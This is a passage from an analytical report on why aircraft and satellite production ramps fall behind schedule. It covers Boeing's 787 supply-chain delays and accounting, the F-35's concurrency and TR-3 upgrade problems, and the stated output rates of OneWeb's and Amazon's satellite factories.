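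Aircraft makers call a task that moves down the line with an unfinished section "travelled work". Boeing's mechanics had to do it out of sequence. A cable that is easy to run through an open section of fuselage may be hard to install later, when finished ducts and panels may have to be removed first. Some partners' production records were incomplete or lost, so the mechanics often had to work out what someone else had already done. Replacing the temporary fasteners was also slow, because nobody had fully documented them. Zhao quotes Boeing's explanation: "we underestimated how long it takes to do someone else's work".

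Boeing expected Exostar, a computer system its partners shared, to warn of such trouble. The system would alert a partner when one of its suppliers fell behind, and alert Boeing if the partner did not fix the problem. Sodhi and Tang report that some lower-tier suppliers did not enter accurate or timely information, so neither the partners nor Boeing learned of shortages soon enough. Vought lacked the staff to integrate its section's systems and, without telling Boeing, hired another firm to coordinate its suppliers. Sodhi and Tang also fault Boeing's original 787 leadership for including nobody with experience of managing supply-chain risk.

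Between October 2007 and December 2010 Boeing announced seven major delays, which Zhao sorts by cause.

| Announced | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 7 months to first flight | Fastener shortage, unfinished sections, missing records, flight-control software |
| January 2008 | 3 months to first flight | Unfinished and defective sections, slow progress in Boeing's own assembly |
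| April 2008 | 6 months to first flight | The same |
| December 2008 | 6 months to first flight | Fasteners that Boeing's workers had installed wrongly |
| June 2009 | No new date for first flight | Structural weakness where the wings join the body |
| August 2010 | 3 months to first delivery | Engine failure, and too few engines |
| December 2010 | No new date for first delivery | Electrical fire on board |

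The first four delays totalled 22 months and moved the first flight from August 2007 to June 2009. That month Boeing announced the weakness at the wing-body join, and the aircraft flew six months later. So nearly four-fifths of the first flight's delay came before the most serious design flaw became public. A strike by more than 25,000 Boeing workers in 2008 also delayed the programme, though Zhao attributes only three of the 40 months of delay to strikes.

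Punctual suppliers would not have saved the full 22 months. The wing-body join was weak regardless of when the fasteners arrived, and Boeing would still have needed time to find and correct the flaw. The join depended on work by Boeing, Fuji and Mitsubishi, so all three could easily miss a mistake there. Boeing designed a reinforcement and had to install it inside aircraft it had already built.

Boeing had planned nine months between the first flight and the first delivery but needed 21. A Rolls-Royce engine failed during a ground test in 2010, and a few months later an electrical fire broke out on a test flight. Zhao puts the total cost overrun by the first delivery at $11 billion or more: roughly $5 billion in penalties to customers, $3.5 billion in extra research and development, and $2.5 billion in write-offs.

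Meanwhile, Boeing bought some of its most troubled partners. Vought and Alenia jointly owned Global Aeronautica, which joined fuselage sections in Charleston, South Carolina. According to Zhao, the venture employed low-wage workers without aerospace experience and did not train them in the regulator's rules until the job was overdue. Boeing bought Vought's half in 2008. In 2009 it bought Alenia's half, and Vought's own factory in Charleston, for about $580 million. The purchases gave Boeing control over the late work but reversed much of the plan to have others pay for the factories.

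### Whether the partners had reason to be late

Zhao claims that firms caused many of the delays deliberately, because the contracts made it profitable to be late. A company that works slowly saves money on overtime, testing and skilled staff, while the risk-sharing contracts spread the cost of the delay across all the partners.

An invented example with two firms shows how delays can create what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A supplier builds a section and an assembler then installs it. Either can save $30 million by taking six months longer, but each such delay costs each firm $20 million in overheads and late revenue. If only one firm is slow, it gains $10 million and the other loses $20 million. Each firm is therefore $10 million better off being slow, whatever the other does. But if both are slow, each saves $30 million and loses $40 million, so both end up $10 million worse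 off than if they had been on time.

Firms that work in parallel have a slightly different problem. If the rear fuselage is going to be a year late, the wing maker gains nothing by finishing early, because Boeing pays nobody until the whole aircraft is ready. Sodhi and Tang also see this weakness in the contracts, but say only that it may have tempted partners to slow down.

Zhao argues that the delays were deliberate, mainly on the grounds that experienced firms would not make such elementary mistakes by accident. Vought received its assignment in November 2003 but waited until May 2006 to build its plant, a year before the first section was due. It relied on student inspectors because it could not attract qualified ones. But Zhao also reports that Vought had no engineering department when Boeing chose it, and such a firm is likely to be late whatever its contract rewards. The theory fits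 Boeing even less well, because Boeing owed its customers billions in penalties, and any saving from haggling over fasteners was tiny compared with the cost of waiting for them. The contracts probably gave everyone less reason to hurry, but that is a weaker claim than Zhao's that the firms chose to be late.

Zhao proposes that partners share the cost of delays nobody could control, and that each firm pay for the delays it could have avoided, including the damage to the other partners. Deciding which delays were avoidable would probably be hard, given the dispute about whether fasteners can take 60 weeks. Zhao also accepts that the scheme suits projects with modest technical novelty better than very inventive ones.

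### Ten, twelve and fourteen a month

In October 2007 Boeing expected to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009. It delivered the 109th around the end of 2013, four years late, for a stretch factor of 2.8. The delay was somewhat worse than for the first delivery because Boeing also increased its production rate more slowly than planned.

Boeing's later production-rate targets were much better. When it promised in August 2009 to build ten aircraft a month in late 2013, it already knew about the unfinished sections and the problem with the wing-body join, and it gave itself more than four years to reach that rate.

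| Target | When Boeing set it | Promised for | When the line reached it | First calendar year in which deliveries averaged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month | August 2009 | Late 2013 | Around the end of 2013 | 2015 |
| 12 a month | October 2013 | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 |
| 14 a month | October 2013 | By the end of the decade | First half of 2019 | None |
| 10 a month again | November 2022 | 2025 or 2026 | Not by late 2026 | None so far |

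Boeing's stated production rate is how often an aircraft moves through the line. Boeing counts a delivery when the customer takes over the aircraft, which may be weeks or years later. The next table gives both production rates and deliveries.

| Year | Stated production rate per month | Deliveries | Deliveries per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rising to 5 | 46 | 3.8 |
| 2013 | Rising from 5 to 10 | 65 | 5.4 |
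| 2014 | 10 | 114 | 9.5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 135 | 11.3 |
| 2016 | Rising from 10 to 12 | 137 | 11.4 |
| 2017 | 12 | 136 | 11.3 |
| 2018 | 12 | 145 | 12.1 |
| 2019 | Rising from 12 to 14 | 158 | 13.2 |
| 2020 | Falling from 14 | 53 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 5, then about 2 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2022 | Very low | 31 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | Rising to 5 | 73 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | About 5 | 51 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | Rising from 5 to 8 | 88 | 7.3 |

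In 2015 Boeing delivered more 787s than its line produced, because it was also handing over early aircraft that had been parked while mechanics corrected them. In 2013 it had built more than it delivered. The lithium-ion batteries on two 787s failed that January, regulators grounded the whole fleet, and Boeing stopped deliveries for more than three months. It kept building during that time and even raised its production rate. Steve Eppinger, a professor quoted in MIT Sloan's *Will risk result in reward for Boeing's Dreamliner*, blames the 787's troubles mainly on putting new technology into a highly complex system, where engineers struggle to trace a failure to its cause, and less on the technology itself.

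After 2013 Boeing increased its production rate reliably but slowly. It took more than five years to go from ten aircraft a month to 14, and at that pace output takes over ten years to double. Boeing had no urgent reason to go faster, since airlines' demand for long-haul aircraft is limited. It also gave suppliers more than two years' notice of the step to 12 and more than five years' notice of the step to 14, so they had time to add machines and people. The record from 2013 to 2019 therefore shows that Boeing could meet modest targets announced years in advance.

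### Deferred production cost

The early 787s cost far more to build than Boeing received for them, but its profits did not show this directly. Under its accounting method, Boeing estimates the average cost per aircraft over a large block of a programme's aircraft and records that average as the cost of each one it delivers. If an early aircraft costs more, Boeing carries the excess on its balance sheet as an asset called *deferred production cost*. Later aircraft should cost less than the average, and the difference reduces this balance.

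Take a block of four aircraft that cost $500 million in total, or $125 million on average.

| Aircraft | Actual cost | Cost charged in the accounts | Balance carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200 million | $125 million | $75 million |
| Second | $140 million | $125 million | $90 million |
| Third | $100 million | $125 million | $65 million |
| Fourth | $60 million | $125 million | None |

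If each aircraft sells for $150 million, the accounts show a $25 million profit on each one, even though the first cost the company $50 million more than it sold for. The balance grows while new aircraft cost more than the average and peaks when they begin to cost less.

The 787's balance peaked at about $28.7 billion in early 2016, four and a half years after the first delivery. In 2011 Boeing had expected a peak of around $20 billion. Boeing had delivered 393 aircraft by the end of March 2016, so the balance came to about $73 million per delivered aircraft. At an interest rate of 5%, financing that balance would cost over $1.4 billion a year, so a company with a late ramp keeps paying for the delay long after output has recovered.

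The learning curve gives a rough check on the timing. If the cost of aircraft number X is A·X^b, and the block contains N aircraft, then cost per aircraft falls to the block's average at about

X = N·(1 + b)^(−1/b).

Boeing was using a block of 1,300 at the time. With a b of −0.25, the value Atkinson and Harris found for labour on jet engines, the balance should peak near aircraft number 411, very close to 393. Some of this agreement is luck, because Boeing was also introducing a longer version of the 787 and renegotiating prices with suppliers. But the formula suggests that a peak after several hundred aircraft is normal for a block this large and need not mean that learning had stalled.

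Critics of the method point out that the asset's value depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. Boeing recovers the money if it sells the later aircraft in the block at the expected prices and builds them at the expected cost. The balance had fallen below $19 billion by the end of 2019. A year later, Boeing was building far fewer aircraft, and for a time it could not deliver them.

### How Boeing lost the rate

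Boeing first decided to cut 787 production because new orders had been weak. In October 2019, only months after reaching 14 aircraft a month, it announced a reduction to 12. The pandemic then sharply reduced long-haul travel, and Boeing lowered its planned rate several more times. In early 2021 it closed the 787 line in Everett and moved all final assembly to Charleston, giving up much of the physical capacity that had supported the old rate.

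In a separate quality problem, inspectors found gaps between fuselage sections that exceeded the limit of five thousandths of an inch, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. This problem also came from building the aircraft from large sections, since each must match its neighbour almost exactly around its whole circumference. Boeing stopped deliveries in late 2020, resumed them briefly in the spring of 2021, and stopped again that May. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not let deliveries restart until August 2022. By then about 120 787s were awaiting delivery, as finished F-35 fighters later would while their customer held off accepting them.

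Production never stopped completely, but it was very expensive to run the plant at about two aircraft a month when it was designed for several times as many. Accounting rules require a company to record the cost of an abnormally idle factory as it arises, rather than spread it over later aircraft. In January 2022 Boeing estimated these abnormal costs at about $2 billion, and it took a separate charge of $3.5 billion for delays and customer compensation.

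Boeing then took more than three years, until late 2025, to get back to eight a month. In its first ramp, it had reached ten a month about 28 months after the first delivery. That comparison makes the first ramp look faster than it was, because Boeing's workers had been assembling 787s since 2007, four years before they delivered one. Even so, the second ramp should have been much easier, because Boeing had already built about 1,000 787s.

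Wright's law would not have predicted this difficulty, because it depends on cumulative output, which never falls. A production rate depends on things a company can lose: trained workers, suppliers' staff and machines, stocks of parts, and a regulator's trust. When Boeing went from 14 aircraft a month to two, its suppliers lost about six-sevenths of their 787 work, and many laid people off. Each had to raise its own output again before Boeing could finish raising its production rate. Boeing's mechanics also spent a long time inspecting and fixing the stored aircraft.

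Those stored aircraft made the recovery look faster than it was. Boeing delivered 73 of the jets in 2023, about six a month, while its line was still working up to five a month. Deliveries fell to 51 in 2024, when fewer aircraft were left in storage and seats and other parts were in short supply.

### Engines and seats in 2026

Boeing planned to raise 787 production from eight a month to ten during 2026, but production fell below eight in the first quarter. Grant Holve, an analyst at the research firm Forecast International, describes a "constantly shifting bottleneck" in *787 Instability Threatens Program's Ramp-Up Timeline and Boeing's Broader Commercial Aircraft Deliveries*. Late deliveries of the GEnx, the General Electric engine that many airlines choose for the 787, held production down at the start of the year. Boeing delivered 15 of the aircraft that quarter, or five a month (Boeing,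 2026).

By May the engines were arriving more reliably and production was returning to eight a month, but business-class seats were now delaying deliveries. Each airline chooses its own seats, and many of the newest designs are small private suites. Regulators have to certify that a seat protects its occupant in a crash and does not block the way out. Until they do, Boeing may be unable to deliver an otherwise complete aircraft with those seats in use. Holve points out that Boeing had by then used up the stored aircraft that had earlier covered such gaps. In July, the dpa-AFX news agency report *Boeing kämpft immer noch mit Engpässen bei Zulieferern* (2026) still listed both engines and seats as problems.

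A simple model helps explain why the bottleneck keeps moving. Suppose 50 partners have independent delays that average one month and follow an exponential distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are long. The expected delay of the last partner is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50, or 4.5 months. If Boeing helps that partner deliver on time, the aircraft still waits an average of 3.5 months for the next-latest partner. Boeing would have to get the 19 latest partners to deliver on time to bring the average wait below a month.

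The model assumes that once a supplier has fixed its problems, it won't cause delays again, which is too optimistic for the 787. Engines delayed the aircraft in 2010 and again in 2026, from a different maker each time, and seats delayed it in 2024 and 2026. A supplier that can keep up with five aircraft a month may not keep up with eight, and a new seat needs its own certification even if the last one was certified smoothly.

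Outsourcing is only part of the explanation. Over the same months, Boeing failed to raise production of its smaller 737 from 42 a month to 47 on time. Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) traces this to wings, which Boeing makes itself. A company has more power to fix a slow step that it does itself, as Tesla found with its battery modules, but in-house steps can still be slow.

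Boeing's date for the higher 787 rate slipped during 2026. In mid-July, Boeing (2026) was still preparing to go to ten aircraft a month "later this year". In September, chief executive Kelly Ortberg admitted that moving to higher rates was "taking a bit longer than what I had anticipated", and *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*, from the aviation research firm CAPA, put ten a month in 2027. *波音(BA.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news service 智通财经, reports that on the October 27 earnings call Ortberg expected to begin the move to ten before the end of the year. Both timelines could hold, since Boeing could start raising the rate in December and reach ten many months later. By October, however, "moving to ten in 2026" had come to mean starting the increase by the end of the year.

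Boeing said in its third-quarter results that day that 787 production was stable at eight a month, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*. It delivered 22 in the quarter, or 7.3 a month. On the call, Ortberg said that engine deliveries were the main constraint on reaching ten a month and that seat certification was making aircraft deliveries uneven from month to month. Finance chief Jay Malave expected 2026 deliveries to be near the low end of a range of 90 to 100, compared with 88 in 2025.

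Boeing's commercial aircraft division had an operating loss of $697 million in the third quarter. According to Airways Magazine's *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*, the company attributed the loss to a less favourable mix of aircraft, higher supply-chain costs, and higher projected costs from future changes in production rates. The loss covers all of Boeing's airliners, and the company did not say how much came from the 787.

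Boeing delivered eleven 787s in October 2026 (Catchpole, 2026, *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*). That is more than its target of ten a month, but it was probably a burst of aircraft whose paperwork had come through. From July to October Boeing delivered 33, an average of 8.25 a month, which fits a line running steadily at eight. Air New Zealand accepted two of October's aircraft although European regulators had not yet certified the sleeping pods in their economy cabins. An airline willing to wait for one feature can thus shorten the queue a little.

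Higher rates will also require more floor space. Boeing is putting up a second final assembly building in Charleston, which will add a third production line, and it expects most of the extra capacity in the second half of 2027. According to 智通财经's account of the October call, Malave's financial plan puts 787 production at close to 12 a month in 2029, which would still be fewer than Boeing built each month ten years earlier.

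## F-35 fighter

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds, mostly in Fort Worth, Texas, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and 19 other countries. An airline will usually wait for a complete 787, even when only the seats are delaying it, but the US military has accepted well over a hundred F-35s that could not yet fight, and a few that had no radar. Lockheed's delivery figures are therefore a poor guide to the number of usable fighters.

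### Buying jets before testing ends

Concurrency means building a product in quantity before finishing its design and testing. F-35 production started in 2006, the year of the first test flight, and the United States and its partners bought hundreds of jets while testing continued. If the tests go well, the customer gets its fleet years earlier, and workers and suppliers move down the learning curve in the meantime. The risk is that a fault found in testing will be present in every jet already built.

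The number of jets that need repair equals the production rate multiplied by the time it takes to find the fault and get a corrected part onto the line. Suppose a factory builds four jets a month, a test reveals a cracking part after 24 months, and engineers need another 12 months to start installing a stronger one. By then the factory has built 144 jets with the weak part. At one jet a month, it would have built 36. If each repair costs $500,000, the faster rate adds $54 million to the repair cost for this one fault. The customer also gets 108 more jets, so the faster rate may still be worth it if the faults are few and minor.

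The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) describes parts that cracked or corroded early, came loose, or needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Many of these faults were found in durability tests, which simulate years of use. When a jet doesn't fully meet its contract, Lockheed has to ask the government to accept it anyway. GAO counted 830 different requests. In March 2025, 475 of them were still open, some after 15 years, and jets delivered since 2018 have come with about 40 each. Programme officials attribute the requests largely to concurrency, meaning that production began before development and testing were finished. They also told the auditors that most of the faults carry little risk, but had no data to support this.

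The F-35 programme's estimated total cost rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012. GAO names concurrency, which means producing aircraft while still developing and testing them, as a major cause. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called the decision to start production so long before flight testing "acquisition malpractice".

In 2002 the Defense Department planned to buy 1,591 F-35s for US forces through 2017. By 2012 it had cut that figure to 365, partly so that fewer jets would need repairs later. It also kept moving the date of the full-rate production decision, the formal approval to buy at the planned top rate once operational testing is complete. That approval came on March 12, 2024. The table compares that date with those in three of the programme's official plans, treating each planned date as mid-year.

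| Plan adopted | Planned full-rate decision | Slip | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | 2012 | 12 years | 2.1 |
| March 2007 | 2013 | 11 years | 2.7 |
| March 2012 | 2019 | 5 years | 1.6 |

One of the last obstacles was a simulator for complex battles that testers cannot stage in the air, which was itself years late.

By March 2024 the decision had little practical effect. Lockheed had delivered 992 production jets by the end of 2023, all of them officially part of "low-rate" production. Annual deliveries had nearly tripled, from 46 in 2016 to 134 in 2019. The slip in the table is therefore a much better measure of how late the testing finished than of how late the factory was.

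### Technology Refresh 3

With the original testing nearly over, the programme started a second round of concurrency with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion upgrade. TR-3 gives the F-35 a faster central processor, more memory, and new software and sensors. The sensors show the pilot everything around the jet and detect incoming missiles. Many of the improvements in Block 4, a larger package of new weapons and electronics, depend on TR-3.

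Lockheed began installing TR-3 in new jets before it worked. The processor's design was immature, so its supplier delivered fewer units than planned, and those units arrived late and had defects. The software was unstable on the ground and in flight. Test pilots found that it did not start reliably and had trouble with the radar and cockpit displays.

In July 2023 the US military stopped accepting the new jets because they lacked working TR-3 hardware and software. Lockheed kept assembling them and parked them at its own facilities. The number in storage peaked at about 110, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

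Deliveries resumed a year later with TR-3 still unfinished, because the programme office had lowered its standard for acceptance. It agreed to take jets provisionally for training rather than leave potentially more than 100 of them on contractors' property, where one accident or storm could damage many. *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* (Losey, 2024) quotes James Hecker, the general in charge of US air forces in Europe, as warning, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over". By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 jets that were not ready for combat, including all those in long-term storage.

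The programme withholds about $5 million for each such jet, or about $870 million for 174 jets, and releases part of the money when Lockheed meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work. 19FortyFive (2026) puts one contract option at $7.8 billion for 126 jets, or $62 million each, so the government holds back only roughly 8% of the price and pays the rest before the jets can be used in combat.

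Assembly, acceptance and readiness for combat can thus be years apart. A jet that left the assembly line in August 2023 counted as built that month, but the military might not have accepted it until late 2024. In 2025 Lockheed expected to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years behind schedule.

Delivery counts can greatly overstate the growth in usable jets. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the US fleet grew from about 450 jets in fiscal year 2021 to more than 800 in fiscal year 2025, while the share of time that a jet could perform all its missions fell from 38% to 25%. Multiplying the two gives an average of about 170 fully capable jets in 2021 and 200 in 2025, an increase of less than 20% in a fleet that grew by nearly 80%. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover only the jets that are with F-35 units. Air Force officials attributed the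 fall in 2025 partly to new jets that arrived unable to fly missions because of the software delays, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion work.

### Late jets, late engines and missing parts

Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Pratt & Whitney delivered 123 engines, also all late, by an average of 155 days, up from 68. A factory can deliver every jet 60 days late and still run at its full planned rate, if the delay stays constant. But the F-35's average delay nearly quadrupled in a year, which means deliveries were falling further behind orders.

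When GAO published its findings, late engines had not yet slowed aircraft production because the jets were running even later. An engine could be five months late and still arrive in time. Pratt & Whitney was already starting work on engines four months behind schedule because its suppliers were late. The engine line could therefore become the bottleneck once Lockheed solves its own problems, much as Tesla's general assembly line did once battery modules were plentiful.

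Lockheed also lacked parts. In February 2025, it had 52 jets in storage because they were waiting for parts and the line had no room for them. The last stage of the line had more than 4,000 parts shortages, compared with a historical average of around 2,000. More than 1,600 of the shortages involved TR-3 hardware. That leaves up to about 2,400 others, still somewhat more than the average, so Lockheed would have had a supply problem even without TR-3. Lockheed caused some of the trouble itself, because it makes the flap on the front of the wing, which has been one of the main causes of production delays since 2023.

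In October 2024, 87 suppliers, or 27% of the F-35's total, were late with 361 different parts, which implies about 320 suppliers in all. If their delays were independent, each would have to be on time 99.97% of the time for Lockheed to have a full set of parts nine times out of ten. No supplier is that punctual, so a programme of this size needs stocks of parts and spare capacity. The F-35's suppliers also have to make spares for a growing fleet.

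### Fees for late jets

Both contractors could earn incentive fees, in addition to their ordinary profit, for good performance, including on-time delivery. The contract for jets that Lockheed delivered between 2021 and 2024 let it earn part of the fee on a jet up to 60 days late, though the amount fell each day. A later contract extended the limit to 75 days and did not reduce the fee for the first 15.

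The actual sums are confidential, but a hypothetical fee of $1 million that shrinks evenly to zero over 60 days would fall by about $17,000 a day. The contractor would still earn $500,000 for a jet that was 30 days late, but nothing for one that was 61 or 238 days late. Contractors that were slightly late therefore kept most of the fee, while those that were very late had no fee left to hurry for, though Lockheed still had to wait for other payments.

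GAO found that Lockheed earned a large share of the on-time fee for two production lots even though it delivered jets late. For the next group of jets, officials expected it to lose nearly all of the fee because of TR-3. The programme then changed the contract so that Lockheed could earn some of the money in other ways, redirecting more than $100 million to software laboratories and more than $100 million to TR-3 repairs, hardware and test equipment. This was a defensible use of the money, because software and testing were holding up the jets. But Lockheed could reasonably conclude that the government may replace a target if Lockheed misses it badly enough.

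Pratt & Whitney's contract included penalties for lateness, which cost it more than $10 million. It still earned between 37% and 78% of the available fees, worth tens of millions of dollars, because it did well on quality tests and kept engine assembly time down. Assembly time is a bad measure of punctuality when the delay comes from parts that arrive four months late.

### Deliveries in 2025 and 2026

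Lockheed delivered 191 F-35s in 2025, far more than its previous record of 142. Only 98 of those jets were due that year, and the other 93, or 49%, were due in earlier years, the government's contract managers told Bloomberg (*Lockheed’s Record F-35 Jet Deliveries Last Year Come With Caveat*, 2026). Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) presented the year as a sign of the programme's scale and maturity.

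| Period | Jets delivered | What affected the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 142 | |
| 2022 | 141 | |
| 2023 | 98 | Military stopped accepting TR-3 jets in July |
| 2024 | 110 | Acceptance resumed in July |
| 2025 | 191 | 93 jets were due in earlier years |
| First half of 2026 | 51 | Lockheed had delivered 97 in the first half of 2025 |

Lockheed may have built some of the jets due in earlier years late, rather than taking them from storage. Aviation Week's *Lockheed Sets New F-35 Delivery Record* (2026) says only that the total included "dozens" of jets completed in 2024. Lockheed's stated capacity is 156 jets a year, so if it built no more than that in 2025, at least 35 of the 191 jets it delivered came from storage. If all 93 jets due in earlier years were already built, then all 93 came from storage. Stored jets therefore made up between 18% and 49% of the record year's deliveries.

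Averaging over several years removes most of this distortion. Lockheed delivered 399 jets from 2023 to 2025, or 133 a year, which is a fair estimate of its sustained rate. That is 85% of stated capacity, and fewer than the 142 and 141 jets it delivered in the two years before the stoppage.

Deliveries fell sharply in 2026, to 32 in the first quarter and 19 in the second, compared with 50 in the second quarter of 2025 (Lockheed Martin, 2026). Deliveries were bound to fall once the stored jets had gone, but 51 in half a year is about two-thirds of stated capacity. Lockheed did not explain the drop when it reported its results.

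Assembly does not seem to have slowed. Lockheed Martin records revenue as it does the work, not when it delivers a jet, and its F-35 sales in the second quarter were $475 million higher than a year earlier because it did more work on production contracts. The value of work the whole company had done but not yet billed also rose by about $3 billion in six months, though some of that may come from its expanding missile programmes. Lockheed may again have been building jets faster than its customers were accepting them.

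### Jets without radars

Many new jets still lacked full combat capability in 2026. In January, when Lockheed announced the "completion of TR-3", the programme office was still limiting TR-3 jets to training and had not declared them ready for combat, according to Breaking Defense.

Some of the newest F-35s also lack a radar. Northrop Grumman is developing the APG-85 to replace the current radar, the APG-81, starting with jets from the seventeenth production lot, but the new radar is late. The APG-81 can't simply take its place, because the two need different bulkheads, the structural walls that the radar attaches to (*Developments Today's A stealth fighter missing its most critical sensor*). Lockheed proposed a front fuselage that could hold either radar, but the redesign would take about two years.

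The F-35 programme's head told a Senate hearing on June 23, 2026 that the Marine Corps had accepted six jets without radars (Wolfe, 2026, *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*). The jets carry ballast in the nose for balance. The Navy flew new F-4J fighters with lead in their noses for the same reason in the late 1960s, according to Aviation Today's *At Least 15 F-35s DD-250ed Since May 2025* (2026). The Air Force plans to spend $133 million in fiscal year 2031 to fit the APG-85 radar to 14 jets, and about $1.6 billion later to fit it to another 167. That is about $9.5 million a jet, nearly twice what the government withholds for missing combat software.

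Lockheed can meet its contract and still deliver an F-35 without a radar, because the government buys the radar separately and supplies it to Lockheed. The company told Breaking Defense that the APG-85 is outside its production contract. Congressman Rob Wittman, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible for the F-35, said in The Aviationist's *Reports Suggest F-35s Are Being Delivered Without Radar Amid APG-85 Delays* (2026) that the programme had shortened the radar's testing and was trying to compress the schedule further. That may bring radars sooner, but it raises the chance of finding faults after installation, which is how the programme ended up with its long list of repairs.

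### Advice to order fewer jets

In September 2025 GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess how many jets Lockheed can deliver on time and adjust future schedules to match. Officials put maximum capacity at 156 a year, but Lockheed had not met the lower demand of 153, and the department planned no reduction in production until 2032. GAO also recommended that the department redesign the incentive fees and keep proper records of where the jets deviate from their contracts.

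The department agreed with the advice on orders and fees and said it would continue to evaluate both. GAO objected that the department's existing way of evaluating them had caused the problem. By February 2026 the department planned to finish a study of Lockheed's capacity in June and a review of the fees in September. Citing the cost, it declined to set up a full record of deviations until it understood the benefits better. GAO still lists all six of its recommendations as open.

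The department kept ordering jets, and less than four weeks after the advice came out it agreed to terms for up to 296 in two production lots, or 148 per lot (Lockheed Martin (2025)). In October 2026 it announced a ten-year framework with Lockheed to build 156 jets a year, with at least 850 of the total for US forces. The framework is not yet a contract, and Congress must approve and fund it, according to Satam (2026), in *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*.

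The department and Lockheed argue that predictable orders let suppliers invest in machines and materials. That is a sensible response to parts shortages, and Boeing met its 787 targets best when it gave suppliers years of notice. But the framework sets the rate at Lockheed's stated capacity, which leaves no margin for another late upgrade. That rate is about 17% above the 133 jets a year Lockheed averaged from 2023 to 2025.

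### Design, purchasing and the factory

The unfinished design caused most of the lateness in 2024. Most jets delivered in 2023 had the older computers, and they were 61 days late on average. If the factory and its suppliers would have caused about the same delay in 2024 anyway, TR-3 accounts for the other 177 days, or roughly three-quarters of the total. The split is uncertain because shortages of other parts may have worsened too.

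Purchasing decisions determined how many jets the design problem affected. If the department had ordered half as many, TR-3 would probably have arrived no earlier and each jet would have waited about as long, but about 55 jets would have been in storage instead of 110. The department could also have kept buying jets with the older computers, which could fight on delivery, but the programme has no plan to give those jets the Block 4 improvements, so the services would have had more aircraft that soon went out of date. If the line had stopped, Lockheed and its suppliers would have lost trained workers, as Boeing's suppliers did after 2020. So there was a reasonable case for continuing to build in 2023. Changing the bulkhead for a radar that wasn't ready is harder to defend, because GAO had been reporting on TR-3's problems since 2021.

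The factory is also a limit, but a smaller one. It sustained 133 jets a year against a stated rate of 156, a shortfall of 15%, and missing TR-3 hardware caused part of that. During the stoppage, more robots or a second line in Fort Worth would have done almost nothing for deliveries and would mostly have filled the parking areas with undelivered jets sooner. Ordering fewer new jets might have done more for those already in service, because many of the same suppliers make their spare parts.

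## Satellite factories that fell behind their stated rates

Engineers used to build satellites one at a time, and each took more than a year and cost tens of millions of dollars, according to SelectFlorida's *OneWeb Satellites transform space industry with world's first high-volume satellite production facility* (2019). Companies that sell internet service from low orbit need hundreds or thousands of small satellites, and since 2016 they have announced factories that would finish several a day. They also need rockets, which most of them buy from other companies, so a satellite factory can run at its planned rate and still leave customers without service, much as Lockheed kept building F-35s while the military refused to accept them.

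### OneWeb and Airbus in Florida

The start-up OneWeb formed a joint venture with Airbus to build its satellites. In April 2016 it unveiled plans for a factory next to NASA's Kennedy Space Center that would make up to 15 a week (Spaceflight Now, *Florida factory to mass-produce satellites at record pace*, 2016). When the venture opened the plant on July 22, 2019, it promised two satellites a day, one per shift. That is 14 a week if the lines run every day but ten if they stop at weekends, so the second promise may have been a third lower than the first.

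When OneWeb's satellite factory opened, its two production lines were still being commissioned and had not started full-scale production, according to SpaceNews. OneWeb was already behind schedule. When it broke ground on the factory in March 2017, it expected to start launching in early 2018, but its first six satellites, which Airbus built in Toulouse, didn't launch until February 2019. At the factory's opening, chief executive Adrian Steckel still expected to serve some areas in 2020 and the whole world in 2021 (Space Daily).

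OneWeb filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit. New owners restarted the programme, and by late March 2023 it had launched 618, enough to cover the globe.

Airbus and OneWeb did not publish monthly output for their Florida plant, so launches are the best public guide. The plant supplied about 610 satellites in the 44 months after it opened, or 14 a month. At the stated rate of two a day, it would have made 43 a month working only weekdays, or 61 working every day. Its sustained rate was therefore roughly a quarter to a third of its stated capacity.

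That comparison is somewhat unfair to the factory, which lost part of 2020 to the bankruptcy and later had little reason to build quickly. Most of OneWeb's rockets carried 34 to 36 satellites each. At two satellites a day, the plant would have built enough for one of those launches every two and a half to three and a half weeks, and all 610 in 10 to 14 months. The lines may well have run at two a day for weeks at a time, but launch records can't show whether they did.

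The stated rate made more sense for the constellation OneWeb was planning in 2019, which CBS News' *Space-based internet the focus of new OneWeb Florida satellite factory* put at nearly 2,000 satellites. OneWeb built about a third of that number, so a lack of orders, not the machines, caused some of the shortfall.

OneWeb now belongs to the French operator Eutelsat. Its constellation is complete, but it has struggled to win business, which it blames on delays in ground stations and regulatory approvals, according to The Space Review's *Playing catchup*.

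### Amazon's five a day

Amazon plans 3,232 satellites for the first generation of Amazon Leo, the constellation it called Project Kuiper until late 2025. A factory in Kirkland, Washington, is to build all of them.

Amazon raised the rate it promised for Kirkland before the plant had built anything. In October 2022 Dave Limp, then Amazon's devices chief, expected one to three satellites a day and "maybe even a little more", according to Cosmic Log's *Amazon readies factory to build Project Kuiper satellites* (2022). Paul Palcisco, the plant's head, put the peak at four a day in an interview that Amazon published with the same announcement (GeekWire). By mid-2024 Amazon was promising up to five.

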